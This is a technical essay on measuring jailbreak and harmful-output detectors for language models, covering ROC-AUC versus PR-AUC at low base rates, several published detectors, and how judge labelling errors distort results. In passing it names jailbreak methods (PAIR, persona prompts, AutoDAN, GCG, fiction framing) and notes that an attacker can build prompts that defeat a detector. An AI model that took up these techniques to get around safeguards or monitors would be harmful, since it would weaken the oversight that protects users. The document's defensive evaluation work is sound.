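Many researchers believe that PR-AUC is better than ROC-AUC whenever positives are rare. They often cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which argues that precision-recall curves are more informative on highly imbalanced data. On such data, a large increase in the number of false alarms can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly, so the ROC curve hardly changes while precision falls sharply.

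Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. At equal detection rates on the same test set, both detectors have the same number of correct alarms, so the one with fewer false alarms has the higher precision. The detector with the higher ROC-AUC can therefore have the lower PR-AUC only if the curves cross. Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514, because it ranks over half of the positives very highly. The other has a higher ROC-AUC, 0.875, but a PR-AUC of 0.038.

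Saito and Rehmsmeier focus on how people read the plots. One of their simulated classifiers catches 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-alarm rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms and has a precision of about 76%; with 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 and has a precision of about 24%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. They also retested software that searches for a certain type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The tool with the best ROC-AUC, 0.886, had a PR-AUC of 0.054, while the tool with the best PR-AUC, 0.106, had a ROC-AUC of 0.772.

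When harmful completions are rare, a jailbreak detector can have a high ROC-AUC even though almost all of its alarms are false. This is a reason to report precision at the expected base rate, which anyone can calculate from a point on the ROC curve. It doesn't follow that the detector with the higher PR-AUC is better.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that it generally is. They express both areas as averages over a threshold $t$ drawn at random from the scores of the positive cases:

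$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[f(t)], \qquad \text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{g(t)}\right],$$

where $g(t)$ is the flag rate. Dividing by the flag rate gives false alarms more weight at high thresholds, where the detector flags few cases.

If a detector ranks 1,000 conversations by score, ten of them harmful, and puts a harmless one first and a harmful one second, swapping those two raises the precision at that harmful conversation from 1/2 to 1. This adds 0.05 to PR-AUC, calculated as the average precision at the ten harmful conversations. If the last harmful conversation is at rank 501, swapping it with a harmless one at rank 500 adds only 0.000004. Either swap adds about 0.0001 to ROC-AUC. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between PR-AUC and ROC-AUC should depend on which mistakes matter most, and that the rarity of positives isn't enough to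 decide it.

A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed PR-AUC was better than ROC-AUC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source. The claim was wrongly attributed 144 times to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but never said the area under it should replace ROC-AUC.

McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend ROC-AUC when misses are worse, because they expect the operator to choose a low threshold. That reasoning is weaker for a detector on a large chatbot service. A missed jailbreak output may do serious harm, but an operator whose staff can read only a few thousand alarms a day must still set a high threshold. Better ranking among outputs below that threshold then raises ROC-AUC without catching any more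 jailbreaks.

Their fairness argument gives a stronger reason to be cautious about PR-AUC. They prove that when one group of cases has a much lower base rate than another, the correction that raises PR-AUC most is likely to be in the group with the higher base rate. Suppose jailbreak outputs are fairly common in conversations about sex and extremely rare in conversations about chemistry. Developers who choose detectors by PR-AUC might then favour ones that do better on sexual content, even if the chemistry cases are more dangerous. The proof assumes that scores are perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate and that this base rate approaches zero. In tests on real data, the effect was mixed when the groups' base rates were similar and clearer when they were further apart.

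An operator who knows the acceptable false-alarm rate can choose a detector without using either area. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, detector A catches 50% of jailbreak outputs and detector B catches 1%, so A is much better if people must read every alarm. At 10%, A catches 55% and B catches 100%, so B is better if an automatic check can handle 100,000 false alarms per million conversations.

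## Whether rare harmful outputs are also harder to recognise

A detector's precision falls as jailbreak outputs become rarer, but at a fixed threshold it still catches the same share of them. That share changes only if the outputs themselves change, for example if the ones a well-trained model still produces look more like its harmless responses. Rarity and this resemblance are easy to confuse because both lower precision and PR-AUC.

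Take again the imaginary detector whose scores average 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for harmful ones. Suppose that further safety training leaves only jailbreak outputs that score 2 on average, and that the operator keeps the threshold at 2.33:

| Base rate | Average harmful score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 75% | 1% | 43% | 0.98 |
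| 0.01% | 3 | 75% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 2 | 37% | 1% | 27% | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 37% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.92 |

Rarity changes only one of these scores, precision. A change in the outputs themselves also halves the detection rate and lowers ROC-AUC. An operator can keep the detector and look for a cheaper way to check its alarms if harmful outputs are only rarer, but needs a better detector if they are harder to recognise.

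Harmful outputs may become harder to recognise as they become rarer. Safety training works best on requests that resemble its examples, so the remaining failures may be the unusual ones, such as answers hidden in a story or surrounded by warnings. One example is the false-passport response that Angell and colleagues report, which begins by saying that the act is illegal. But harmful outputs could also become easier to recognise, because a model that refuses reliably may use much the same words each time, which would make a harmful answer stand out more.

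### Two detectors on four small models

Luo and Gowda conclude that harmful outputs do become harder to recognise. They call this an "alignment paradox" because safety training makes a model safer but weakens the signals that a detector needs.

One study took harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and sampled one to five responses to each from four small models. Two of the models, distilgpt2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gave harmful responses fairly often, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma seldom did. The study labelled responses with simple rules that checked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like content. Under the any-of-k rule, a prompt counted as positive if at least one of its k sampled responses was labelled harmful.

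Their main detector relies on word frequencies. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a response into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase. In its basic form, the number for a phrase $w$ is

$$\mathrm{tf}(w) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w)$ is how often the phrase occurs in the response, $N$ is the number of responses in the training data and $n_w$ is the number of those that contain the phrase. With 200 training responses, a word that appears in all of them gets a value of zero. A phrase that appears in 50 of them gets 1.4 per occurrence, and one that appears in 5 gets 3.7. *Logistic regression* then learns a weight for each phrase from the labelled examples. To score a new response, it adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A phrase with a positive weight makes the response look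 more harmful, and one with a negative weight makes it look less so.

The second detector compares several responses to the same prompt. If a model refuses twice and complies once, its responses contradict each other, while three answers to a harmless question should mostly agree. Luo and Gowda simplified an existing method built on NegBLEURT, a language model that scores how closely two texts agree in meaning. NegBLEURT is sensitive to negation, so "I can help" and "I can't help" score low even though they share most of their words.

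An *isolation forest* then looks for prompts with unusual scores, without needing labels. It cuts the data at random points until each prompt stands alone, and treats prompts that need few cuts as unusual. Suppose 199 prompts have agreement scores between 0.8 and 1, and one has a score of 0.1. A single random cut between 0.1 and 1 isolates that prompt 78% of the time, while separating two of the other prompts takes many cuts. The forest repeats this with many random sets of cuts and averages the results.

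With three samples per prompt, the word-frequency detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.702 and a PR-AUC of 0.180 on distilgpt2. On Gemma, where about 2% of cases were positive, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.670 and a PR-AUC of 0.051. The inconsistency detector caught more of the harmful cases but raised so many false alarms that its precision was always low. (Luo and Gowda describe that result without giving figures.)

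### How much of the fall is rarity

PR-AUC is the metric that falls sharply, by a factor of 3.5 between distilgpt2 and Gemma. The number of harmful outputs falls by a factor of 4, from 16 to 4. A random detector's PR-AUC equals the base rate, so if the two test sets were the same size, rarity alone would lower it by a factor of 4.

Luo and Gowda don't give the sizes of the sets, but Gemma's four positives, at a base rate of about 2%, imply about 200 cases. If distilgpt2's set was the same size, its base rate was 8%. The detector's PR-AUC would then be about 2.3 times the base rate on distilgpt2 and 2.6 times on Gemma, so it did slightly better relative to chance on Gemma, the safer model. Luo and Gowda don't make this comparison themselves.

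A second calculation gives the same answer. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves, one for harmful outputs and one for harmless ones, and its ROC-AUC is 0.702 on both models, then Gemma's harmful outputs are exactly as easy to recognise as distilgpt2's. Under these assumptions, PR-AUC would be about 0.18 at a base rate of 8% and 0.05 at 2%, almost exactly as measured. The match is this close partly by luck, because there are so few positives, but rarity is enough to explain the fall in PR-AUC.

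ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but its fall from 0.702 to 0.670 is still far too small to be evidence of a real change in the outputs. With 4 positives among 200 cases, the standard error of ROC-AUC is about 0.15, and with 16 it is about 0.075, so the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.17. Gemma's harmful outputs could be much harder or much easier to recognise than distilgpt2's. To measure a true fall of 0.05 at two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 280 harmful outputs from each model, which at Gemma's rate means about 14,000 cases.

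Luo and Gowda write that poor results on well-aligned models may reflect the scarcity of harmful outputs rather than a weak detector, and that scores based on so few positives are unstable. Their data support the scarcity explanation, but not their further claim that the remaining harmful outputs are "less stereotypical".

Their transfer tests count against that claim, if anything. In these tests, they trained the word-frequency detector on one model's responses and tested it on another's, again with three samples per prompt. The ROC-AUCs they discuss include:

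| Trained on | Tested on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

The two highest values are for tests on the two models that seldom gave harmful responses. If safety training had removed recognisable features from the remaining harmful outputs, a detector trained on a more compliant model should have done badly on them. The detector trained on distilgpt2 also did better on Gemma than the 0.670 reported for Gemma itself, possibly because distilgpt2 supplied more harmful examples to learn from. Rarity can weaken a detector in this way even when harmful outputs are easy to recognise, and the remedy is to collect more training examples.

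The same small samples limit these conclusions. Detectors scored 0.52 when transferred from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma and 0.60 in the other direction. Luo and Gowda attribute this gap to detectors learning different cues from different models, but a difference of 0.08 is well within the noise. Their suggestion that training on less aligned models transfers better fits the 0.82 from distilgpt2 but not the 0.52 from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The high score between the two Qwen models fits the idea that related models phrase things alike.

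### What the word-frequency detector learned

Luo and Gowda also looked at which phrases had the largest weights. None of the 50 phrases that most raised the score referred to harm. About a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". Phrases that lowered the score included "unfortunately" and "can not", which are common in refusals, but also "therefore", "conclusion" and "references", which are common in essays. One influential feature was "url_0", apparently left over from data preparation.

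These weights explain some of the detector's mistakes. In one false alarm, the model refused to help with a threatening message and then offered support services, introducing them with "here are some resources". The detector flagged the reply because it was worded like a list of instructions. It would miss harmful help written as a story or a description without such wording.

Luo and Gowda searched the harmful outputs for four of the markers and found them in 3 of 16 outputs from distilgpt2 (19%) and 1 of 4 from Gemma (25%). There is no sign that the safer model's harmful outputs were less formulaic, though 1 in 4 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Luo and Gowda rightly warn that, given these low shares, a detector can't rely on these phrases, but they don't report how often harmless responses contained them. A marker that appears in 19% of harmful responses is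 useful evidence of harm only if it is rarer in harmless ones.

The two models also differ in much more than safety training. Distilgpt2 is an old text-completion model whose output often becomes incoherent, while Gemma is a modern model that writes fluently. A detector based on wording could do better or worse on Gemma's outputs just because Gemma writes differently.

### Whether three samples are enough

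Luo and Gowda advise taking about three samples per prompt. This has a further drawback for testing a detector, because three samples left only four positives on Gemma.

They also warn that larger samples bring more variability, which can be true in absolute terms. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 1 percentage point at a success rate of 2% and 1.5 points at 5%. But relative to the rate, the error falls from about a half to less than a third, and the evaluator has ten positives instead of four. Apart from cost, the main drawback of sampling more is that a judge's false positives also accumulate.

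None of the four models is close to the frontier, and the larger Qwen model has only 1.5 billion parameters. If a model's elicitation probability were 0.001 for every prompt, sampling 200 prompts three times each would produce 0.6 harmful outputs on average, too few to test any detector.

### Asking a question, and measuring length

Other detectors recognise harmful outputs far better than word frequencies did in these tests. Guo and colleagues gave Jev, the commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, a harmful request and a response from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked Jev whether the response substantively helped with the request, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. Jev received no labelled examples.

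| Test set | Harmful outputs | Share | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 51 of 150 | 34% | 0.965 |
| JailbreakBench, PAIR attack | 15 of 64 | 23% | 0.963 |
| StrongREJECT | 39 of 100 | 39% | 0.993 |
| JailbreakBench, persona attack | 1 of 100 | 1% | 1.000 |

HarmBench is another public set of harmful requests. In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, and in persona attacks the prompt gives the model a role to play. The median over the first three sets was 0.965. Guo and colleagues left the fourth set out of their averages because it has only one positive. Jev got a perfect score on that set by ranking the positive above the other 99 responses, which a random ranking would do with a probability of 1 in 100.

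These results are less impressive given that ranking the responses by length alone, a much cruder method, gave a median ROC-AUC of 0.908. Refusals tend to be shorter than answers, so a long response to a harmful request is probably an answer. Jev put 3.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9.2% for length, so it did improve on length, but much of the task was telling answers from refusals.

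Length is a good clue here only because every request in these sets was harmful. In ordinary traffic, most harmless responses are full answers to harmless questions, and a recipe can be as long as instructions for making a weapon. ROC-AUC against a mixture of harmless responses is the average of its values against each kind, weighted by their shares. Suppose refusals make up 1% of harmless responses, and length has a ROC-AUC of 0.908 against them and 0.5 against the other 99%. Its overall ROC-AUC would be $0.01 \times 0.908 + 0.99 \times 0.5$, or about 0.504, barely better than chance.

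Jev judges content, so it should lose much less in such a move, but the jailbreak figures don't measure the loss. Jev also received the harmful request in plain words. Adding the attack wording changed its ROC-AUC by at most 0.002, which is good evidence that the disguise didn't impair its detection. But on live traffic, a detector would have only the disguised version of the request.

The contrast with the word-frequency results suggests that part of the difficulty in Luo and Gowda's study came from their detector rather than from the outputs. This evidence is not conclusive, because their test sets also included harmless requests. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same responses.

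### Partial and useless answers

Jev's errors are closer to the kind of difficulty that safety training might create. Some of its false alarms on HarmBench were responses that looked compliant but gave nothing usable. In one, Phi-4-mini answered a harmful request with a Shakespeare pastiche that had the topic, length and cooperative tone of a jailbreak output but no practical instructions.

Jev also tended to give debatable cases low probabilities. On StrongREJECT, its average predicted probability of harm was 28%, although 39% of the responses were harmful. Its F1 was 0.82 with a threshold of 50% and 0.92 with a threshold chosen from labelled data. An operator who kept the 50% threshold might conclude that harmful outputs were hard to recognise, when a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

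If safety training replaces full answers with partial ones, any detector will face more cases near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Partial answers judged harmful resemble refusals that include some background information, while those judged harmless resemble jailbreak outputs. ROC-AUC could fall in either case, by an amount that depends partly on where the judge sets the threshold for harm.

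The model that wrote a response can also affect a detector's errors, even if the detector never trained on that model's responses. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with StrongREJECT's standard automatic grader on 1,360 human-labelled responses from four models. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overall, both had a kappa of 0.81. On the responses from GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was 0.67 and the grader's was 0.79. No threshold closed this gap, although the two ranked those responses equally well by ROC-AUC.

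### The confidence of the first token

Some detectors look for signs that a model's tendencies to refuse and to comply are competing. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measure the model's confidence as the probability of the most likely first token of its response, and find that it is often lower for jailbreak attempts than for ordinary prompts. One explanation they offer is that an attack doesn't remove the trained tendency to refuse, so openings that lead to a refusal keep some of the probability. Their detector scores prompts rather than outputs, and it adds almost no computation because the model already calculates these probabilities.

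They make two adjustments to widen the gap. One adds a short instruction to the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant," which tends to raise confidence more on harmless prompts than on attacks, possibly because an attack draws the model's attention away from the instruction. The other divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a temperature, which can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. In their example, one prompt gives three possible tokens raw scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. The second prompt has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (79% against 73%), but the first does at a temperature of 2 (62% against 58%).

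The detector's test set contained equal numbers of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts. The table gives ROC-AUCs against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection. Both columns include the temperature adjustment.

| Model | Without the added instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.71 | 0.89 |
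| Guanaco-13B | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.05 | 0.94 |

A ROC-AUC of 0.05 means that Vicuna-13B was nearly always *more* confident on the attacks than on the harmless prompts. Reversing the rule would give 0.95, but an operator would have to know in advance that this model and attack needed the reverse. Without the added instruction, the ROC-AUC for a group of handwritten attacks on the same model was 0.55, so confidence was barely useful in either direction. The instruction fixes most of this, but an attacker who knows the method can undo the improvement. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.48 against an attack designed to evade it with full access to Vicuna-7B.

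Equal proportions also make the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. At one operating point on Llama2-7B, it caught 93% of AutoDAN prompts and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 10,000 were an AutoDAN attack, about one alarm in 1,400 would be correct.

Rare failures may be harder for this detector to catch. Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, one that leads to harmful help, chosen with probability $p$, and one that leads to a refusal, chosen with probability $1-p$. Its confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. At $p = 0.5$ the confidence is 50%, which looks suspicious, but at $p = 0.03$ it is 97%, which looks like an ordinary confident response. The detector would miss a prompt that produces harmful help 3% of the time, however blatant the harmful output. This example is simplified, since real models have many possible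 first tokens.

By the same reasoning, rare failures should be easier to recognise than common ones with the inconsistency detector. Suppose a user receives a harmful response and the system then samples two more responses to the same prompt. At $p = 0.01$, both are harmless 98% of the time, and if they are refusals they clearly contradict the one the user received. At $p = 0.9$, both are harmful 81% of the time, so there is no inconsistency to detect. This method requires generating three responses instead of one, and it would still raise false alarms on harmless requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a poem.

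### Provoking the refusal again

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, start from the observation that attackers usually need many tries to find a prompt that works. They argue that successful prompts are therefore fragile, and that a small disturbance will often turn one back into a prompt that the model refuses. Their detector, which also scores prompts, tries to cause that refusal:

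1. It takes the *embedding* of a token in the prompt, usually the last one. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. It moves the embedding in steps towards a few "anchor" tokens that earlier experiments found effective for that model, and checks after each step whether the model now refuses.
3. If none of these steps works, it tries random disturbances, and narrows their range when they produce gibberish.
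4. If the model refuses at any point within a fixed number of tries, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise it lets the prompt through.

Lin and colleagues took the positive cases only from prompts that had already jailbroken the model and the harmless cases from two separate sets of ordinary instructions, so the test has no meaningful base rate. The detection rate was 52% to 100% and the false-alarm rate 0% to 2%, depending on the attack and the model. One harmless set had 541 instructions, so even no false alarms on it leaves an upper bound of about 0.55% on the true false-alarm rate, which is too high to be reassuring when attacks are rare.

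The harmless instructions were also easy cases. A defender's question about malware may already be close to the point where the model refuses, and a small disturbance could trigger a refusal just as it does for an attack. Rarity also increases the computation needed, because the search stops early only when the model refuses, so nearly every harmless prompt uses all the tries. Lin and colleagues needed about 50 tries to reach a detection rate of 90%. On traffic that is almost entirely harmless, that means about 50 extra model runs for nearly every prompt.

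Their results allow a rough check on whether rarer successes are harder to recognise. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that builds up a store of strategies, jailbroke three models at very different rates. Lin and colleagues then ran their own detector and two separate guard models on the prompts that had worked:

| Model | Attack success rate | Re-triggered refusal | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner |
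|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 65% | 49% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Llama2-7B | 31% | 68% | 32% | 68% |

All three detectors did worst on Qwen2.5. If rarer successes were harder to recognise, the detectors should have done worst on Llama2, which the attack jailbroke least often. The type of attack seems to matter more than rarity. On Qwen2.5, the GCG attack, which appends a string of nonsense characters, succeeded only 19% of the time, but the re-triggered refusal detector caught every success. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded three times as often, and the same detector caught about half of its successes.

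This is weak evidence about jailbreak outputs because it covers only three models, the detectors judged prompts rather than responses, and a 31% success rate is not rare. GuardReasoner had high detection rates, but it also raised false alarms on 24% of one harmless set and 38% of the other.

The method partly transfers to other models. Lin and colleagues found disturbances on an open model, converted them into word changes and used these to test prompts aimed at commercial models. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, the detector caught 56% of successful prompts on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5 when it tried many substitutions, but only 18% and 22% when it tried one. Anchor tokens from Qwen2.5 also worked on the newer Qwen3, with a reported defence success rate of 87%.

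None of these four studies varied a model's safety training while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could save copies of one model at several stages of that training, collect a few hundred harmful outputs from each, and run the same detector on these outputs and on a single fixed set of harmless responses. This would show whether the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate falls as training progresses. If it stayed the same while harmful outputs became a hundred times rarer, the training would have made them less frequent but no harder for that detector to recognise.

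## How labelling errors distort results when positives are few

A jailbreak experiment needs a judge to decide which outputs are harmful. Judges apply different definitions of harm, and they make mistakes even by their own definitions. When nearly every response is harmless, a judge that mislabels a small share of the harmless ones can produce more false positives than there are real jailbreak outputs.

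### Four meanings of "harmful"

Some judges check only whether the model refused. Others check whether the content is harmful, whether it would help someone who wanted to do harm, or whether that harm would be severe.

A user might pretend to be writing a film script and ask how to knock a company's website offline. The model writes a scene in which a character explains that attackers flood a site with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, and that criminals rent out this service. The scene contains no commands and no information on where to find the service.

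| What the judge asks | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model answer instead of refusing? | Harmful | It wrote the scene |
| Is the content harmful? | Probably harmful | It explains how a real attack works |
| Would it help an attacker? | Harmless | An encyclopaedia gives as much detail |
| Is the harm severe? | Harmless | It gives attackers nothing new |

If the scene also contained working instructions for a well-known public tool, the judge assessing usefulness would call it harmful, but the judge assessing severity probably still wouldn't, because attackers already have the tool.

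The definition of a harmful response affects both the base rate and a detector's measured results. Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses to jailbreak attempts are not refusals, and 10 of those 60 would help an attacker. A detector that flags exactly those 10 makes no errors if only responses that would help an attacker count as harmful, but its detection rate is 17% if every non-refusal counts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, retired in January 2025, used two thresholds. It ranked models on "high harm" responses alone and separately reported figures for high and low harm combined.

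Severity now has a draft standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, and 3 if the model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
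- Capability scope is 0 if the jailbreak works for a single action or target, and 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model, and 3 if a novice can automate the attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

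The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change that rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little to an attacker's capability, since illegal services already sell such attacks. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and it expects companies to handle those cases through their usual policies and security ratings.

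Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak can lose points as other tools improve. In a similar draft of its own, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. One that leads a model to find it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it, and under Anthropic's draft that zero ends the scoring.

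Both drafts rate techniques, but testing a detector requires a label for each response, and even a severe technique can produce many useless responses. The moving baseline also makes old labels go out of date. If an evaluator relabels a test set by severity two years later, some positives will become negatives, and a detector's precision will fall although neither the detector nor the responses have changed. The Forum is taking comments on the first version until December 21 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks.

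### How a few wrong labels become most of the positives

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition. Let $\pi$ be the true share of responses that are harmful, $a$ the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and $b$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. The observed rate, as derived in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is then

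$$\pi_{\text{obs}} = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

This is the formula for a detector's flag rate, because a judge is itself a detector whose alarms are the labels. The base-rate problem therefore affects the labels too. Here are 100,000 responses with a true rate of 0.5%, labelled by a judge with $a = 90\%$ and $b = 2\%$:

| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
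| Labelled harmless | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and about 82% of the labelled positives are false.

A perfect detector would flag the 500 harmful responses and nothing else. Its alarms would include only 450 of the 2,440 responses the judge labelled positive, so it would appear to catch just 18% of jailbreak outputs. A worse detector that repeated all the judge's mistakes would flag the same 2,440 responses and appear perfect, although 82% of its alarms would be false. Developers can produce such a detector by accident if they train and test it on labels from the same judge.

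With the same judge, a perfect detector looks worse and worse as the true rate falls:

| True rate | Observed rate | Labelled positives that are false | Apparent detection rate | Apparent ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% | 92% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% | 18% | 0.59 |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 98% | 2% | 0.51 |

When the labels are correct, ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. Here it does, because most of the "harmful" cases in the comparison are really harmless ones. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector whose true ROC-AUC is $A$ will appear to have

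$$0.5 + (A - 0.5)(\alpha - \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of labelled positives that are really harmful and $\beta$ is the share of labelled negatives that are really harmful. At a true rate of 0.5%, $\alpha$ is 0.184 and $\beta$ is 0.0005, which gives 0.59 for a perfect detector.

A detector can therefore seem to do worse on a safer model only because false labels make up more of the positives. Luo and Gowda, for example, labelled outputs with simple rules. If two of the four positives on Gemma were mislabelled, their detector's measured ROC-AUC of 0.67 would correspond to a true value of about 0.84.

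### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{\pi_{\text{obs}} - b}{a - b}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. In the example it gives $(0.0244 - 0.02)/(0.9 - 0.02) = 0.005$, which is the true rate.

The correction subtracts $b$ from an observed rate that is nearly equal to it, so a small error in $b$ has a large effect on the corrected rate. With an observed rate of 2.44%, the corrected rate is 1.1% if $b$ is 1.5%, 0.5% if $b$ is 2%, and below zero if $b$ is 2.5%.

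Evaluators estimate $b$ by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and find that the judge mislabelled 20, the 95% interval for $b$ is about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.4%. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about 100,000 human-labelled harmless responses. Without the judge, evaluators could reach the same precision with about 20,000 human-labelled responses drawn at random. Using a judge whose false-label rate is four times the true rate can therefore increase the amount of human labelling needed.

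*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide human labels between the two classes to shorten the confidence interval. In this example, nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses, because a change of one percentage point in $b$ moves the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while the same change in $a$ moves it by 0.006 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $a - b$ is small, that is, when the judge barely distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. When positives are rare, the correction can be fragile even if the difference is large, as in the example, where $a - b$ is 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

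Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one dataset, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. With only 94 pairs, the actual false-label rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The study accounts for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the judge's error rates and the papers under review, and reporting the spread of the results. Resampling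 whole papers matters because comments on the same paper are related, and a jailbreak study could resample whole prompts for the same reason.

A corrected rate of zero means that false positives could account for all the positive labels, but it does not show that no response was harmful. Replacing negative corrected rates with zero also biases averages upward. If ten models never give harmful responses, random error will put some of their corrected rates above zero and some below, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves a positive average.

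No correction can help if the judge labels nothing as harmful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the correction gives zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge caught about 20% of defect patterns, so where it did flag defects, the true number might be around five times the flagged number. The paper offers this only as a rough guide, because the observed rate is per conversation turn rather than per pattern.

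### When the judge's errors change from model to model

Measuring a judge's errors once and applying the correction to many models would save a great deal of labelling, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. An earlier study, from December 2024, found that graders' false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 43% depending on the model graded.

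Applying the same correction to every model would be useless if the judge's false positive rate differed widely between them. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 1% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly labels 3% of one model's harmless responses as harmful and 43% of the other's. The judge would label about 4% of the first model's responses as harmful and 43% of the second's. Correcting the second figure with the first model's error rates gives 47%, when the true rate is 1%.

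A safety judge can label the same content differently when its style changes. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes, such as in the style of a model's output, could shift judges' error rates by up to 24 percentage points. A judge tested on blunt, compliant answers may therefore do much worse on hesitant answers or ones written as fiction.

An evaluator who doesn't know the exact error rates may still be able to bound them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets bounds on the judge's error rates and, within those bounds, looks for the failure rate that makes the observed labels most likely. If the observed rate is 2.44%, $b$ is between 1% and 2%, and $a$ is at least 80%, the true rate is between about 0.45% and 1.8%, a wide range that still excludes the observed rate.

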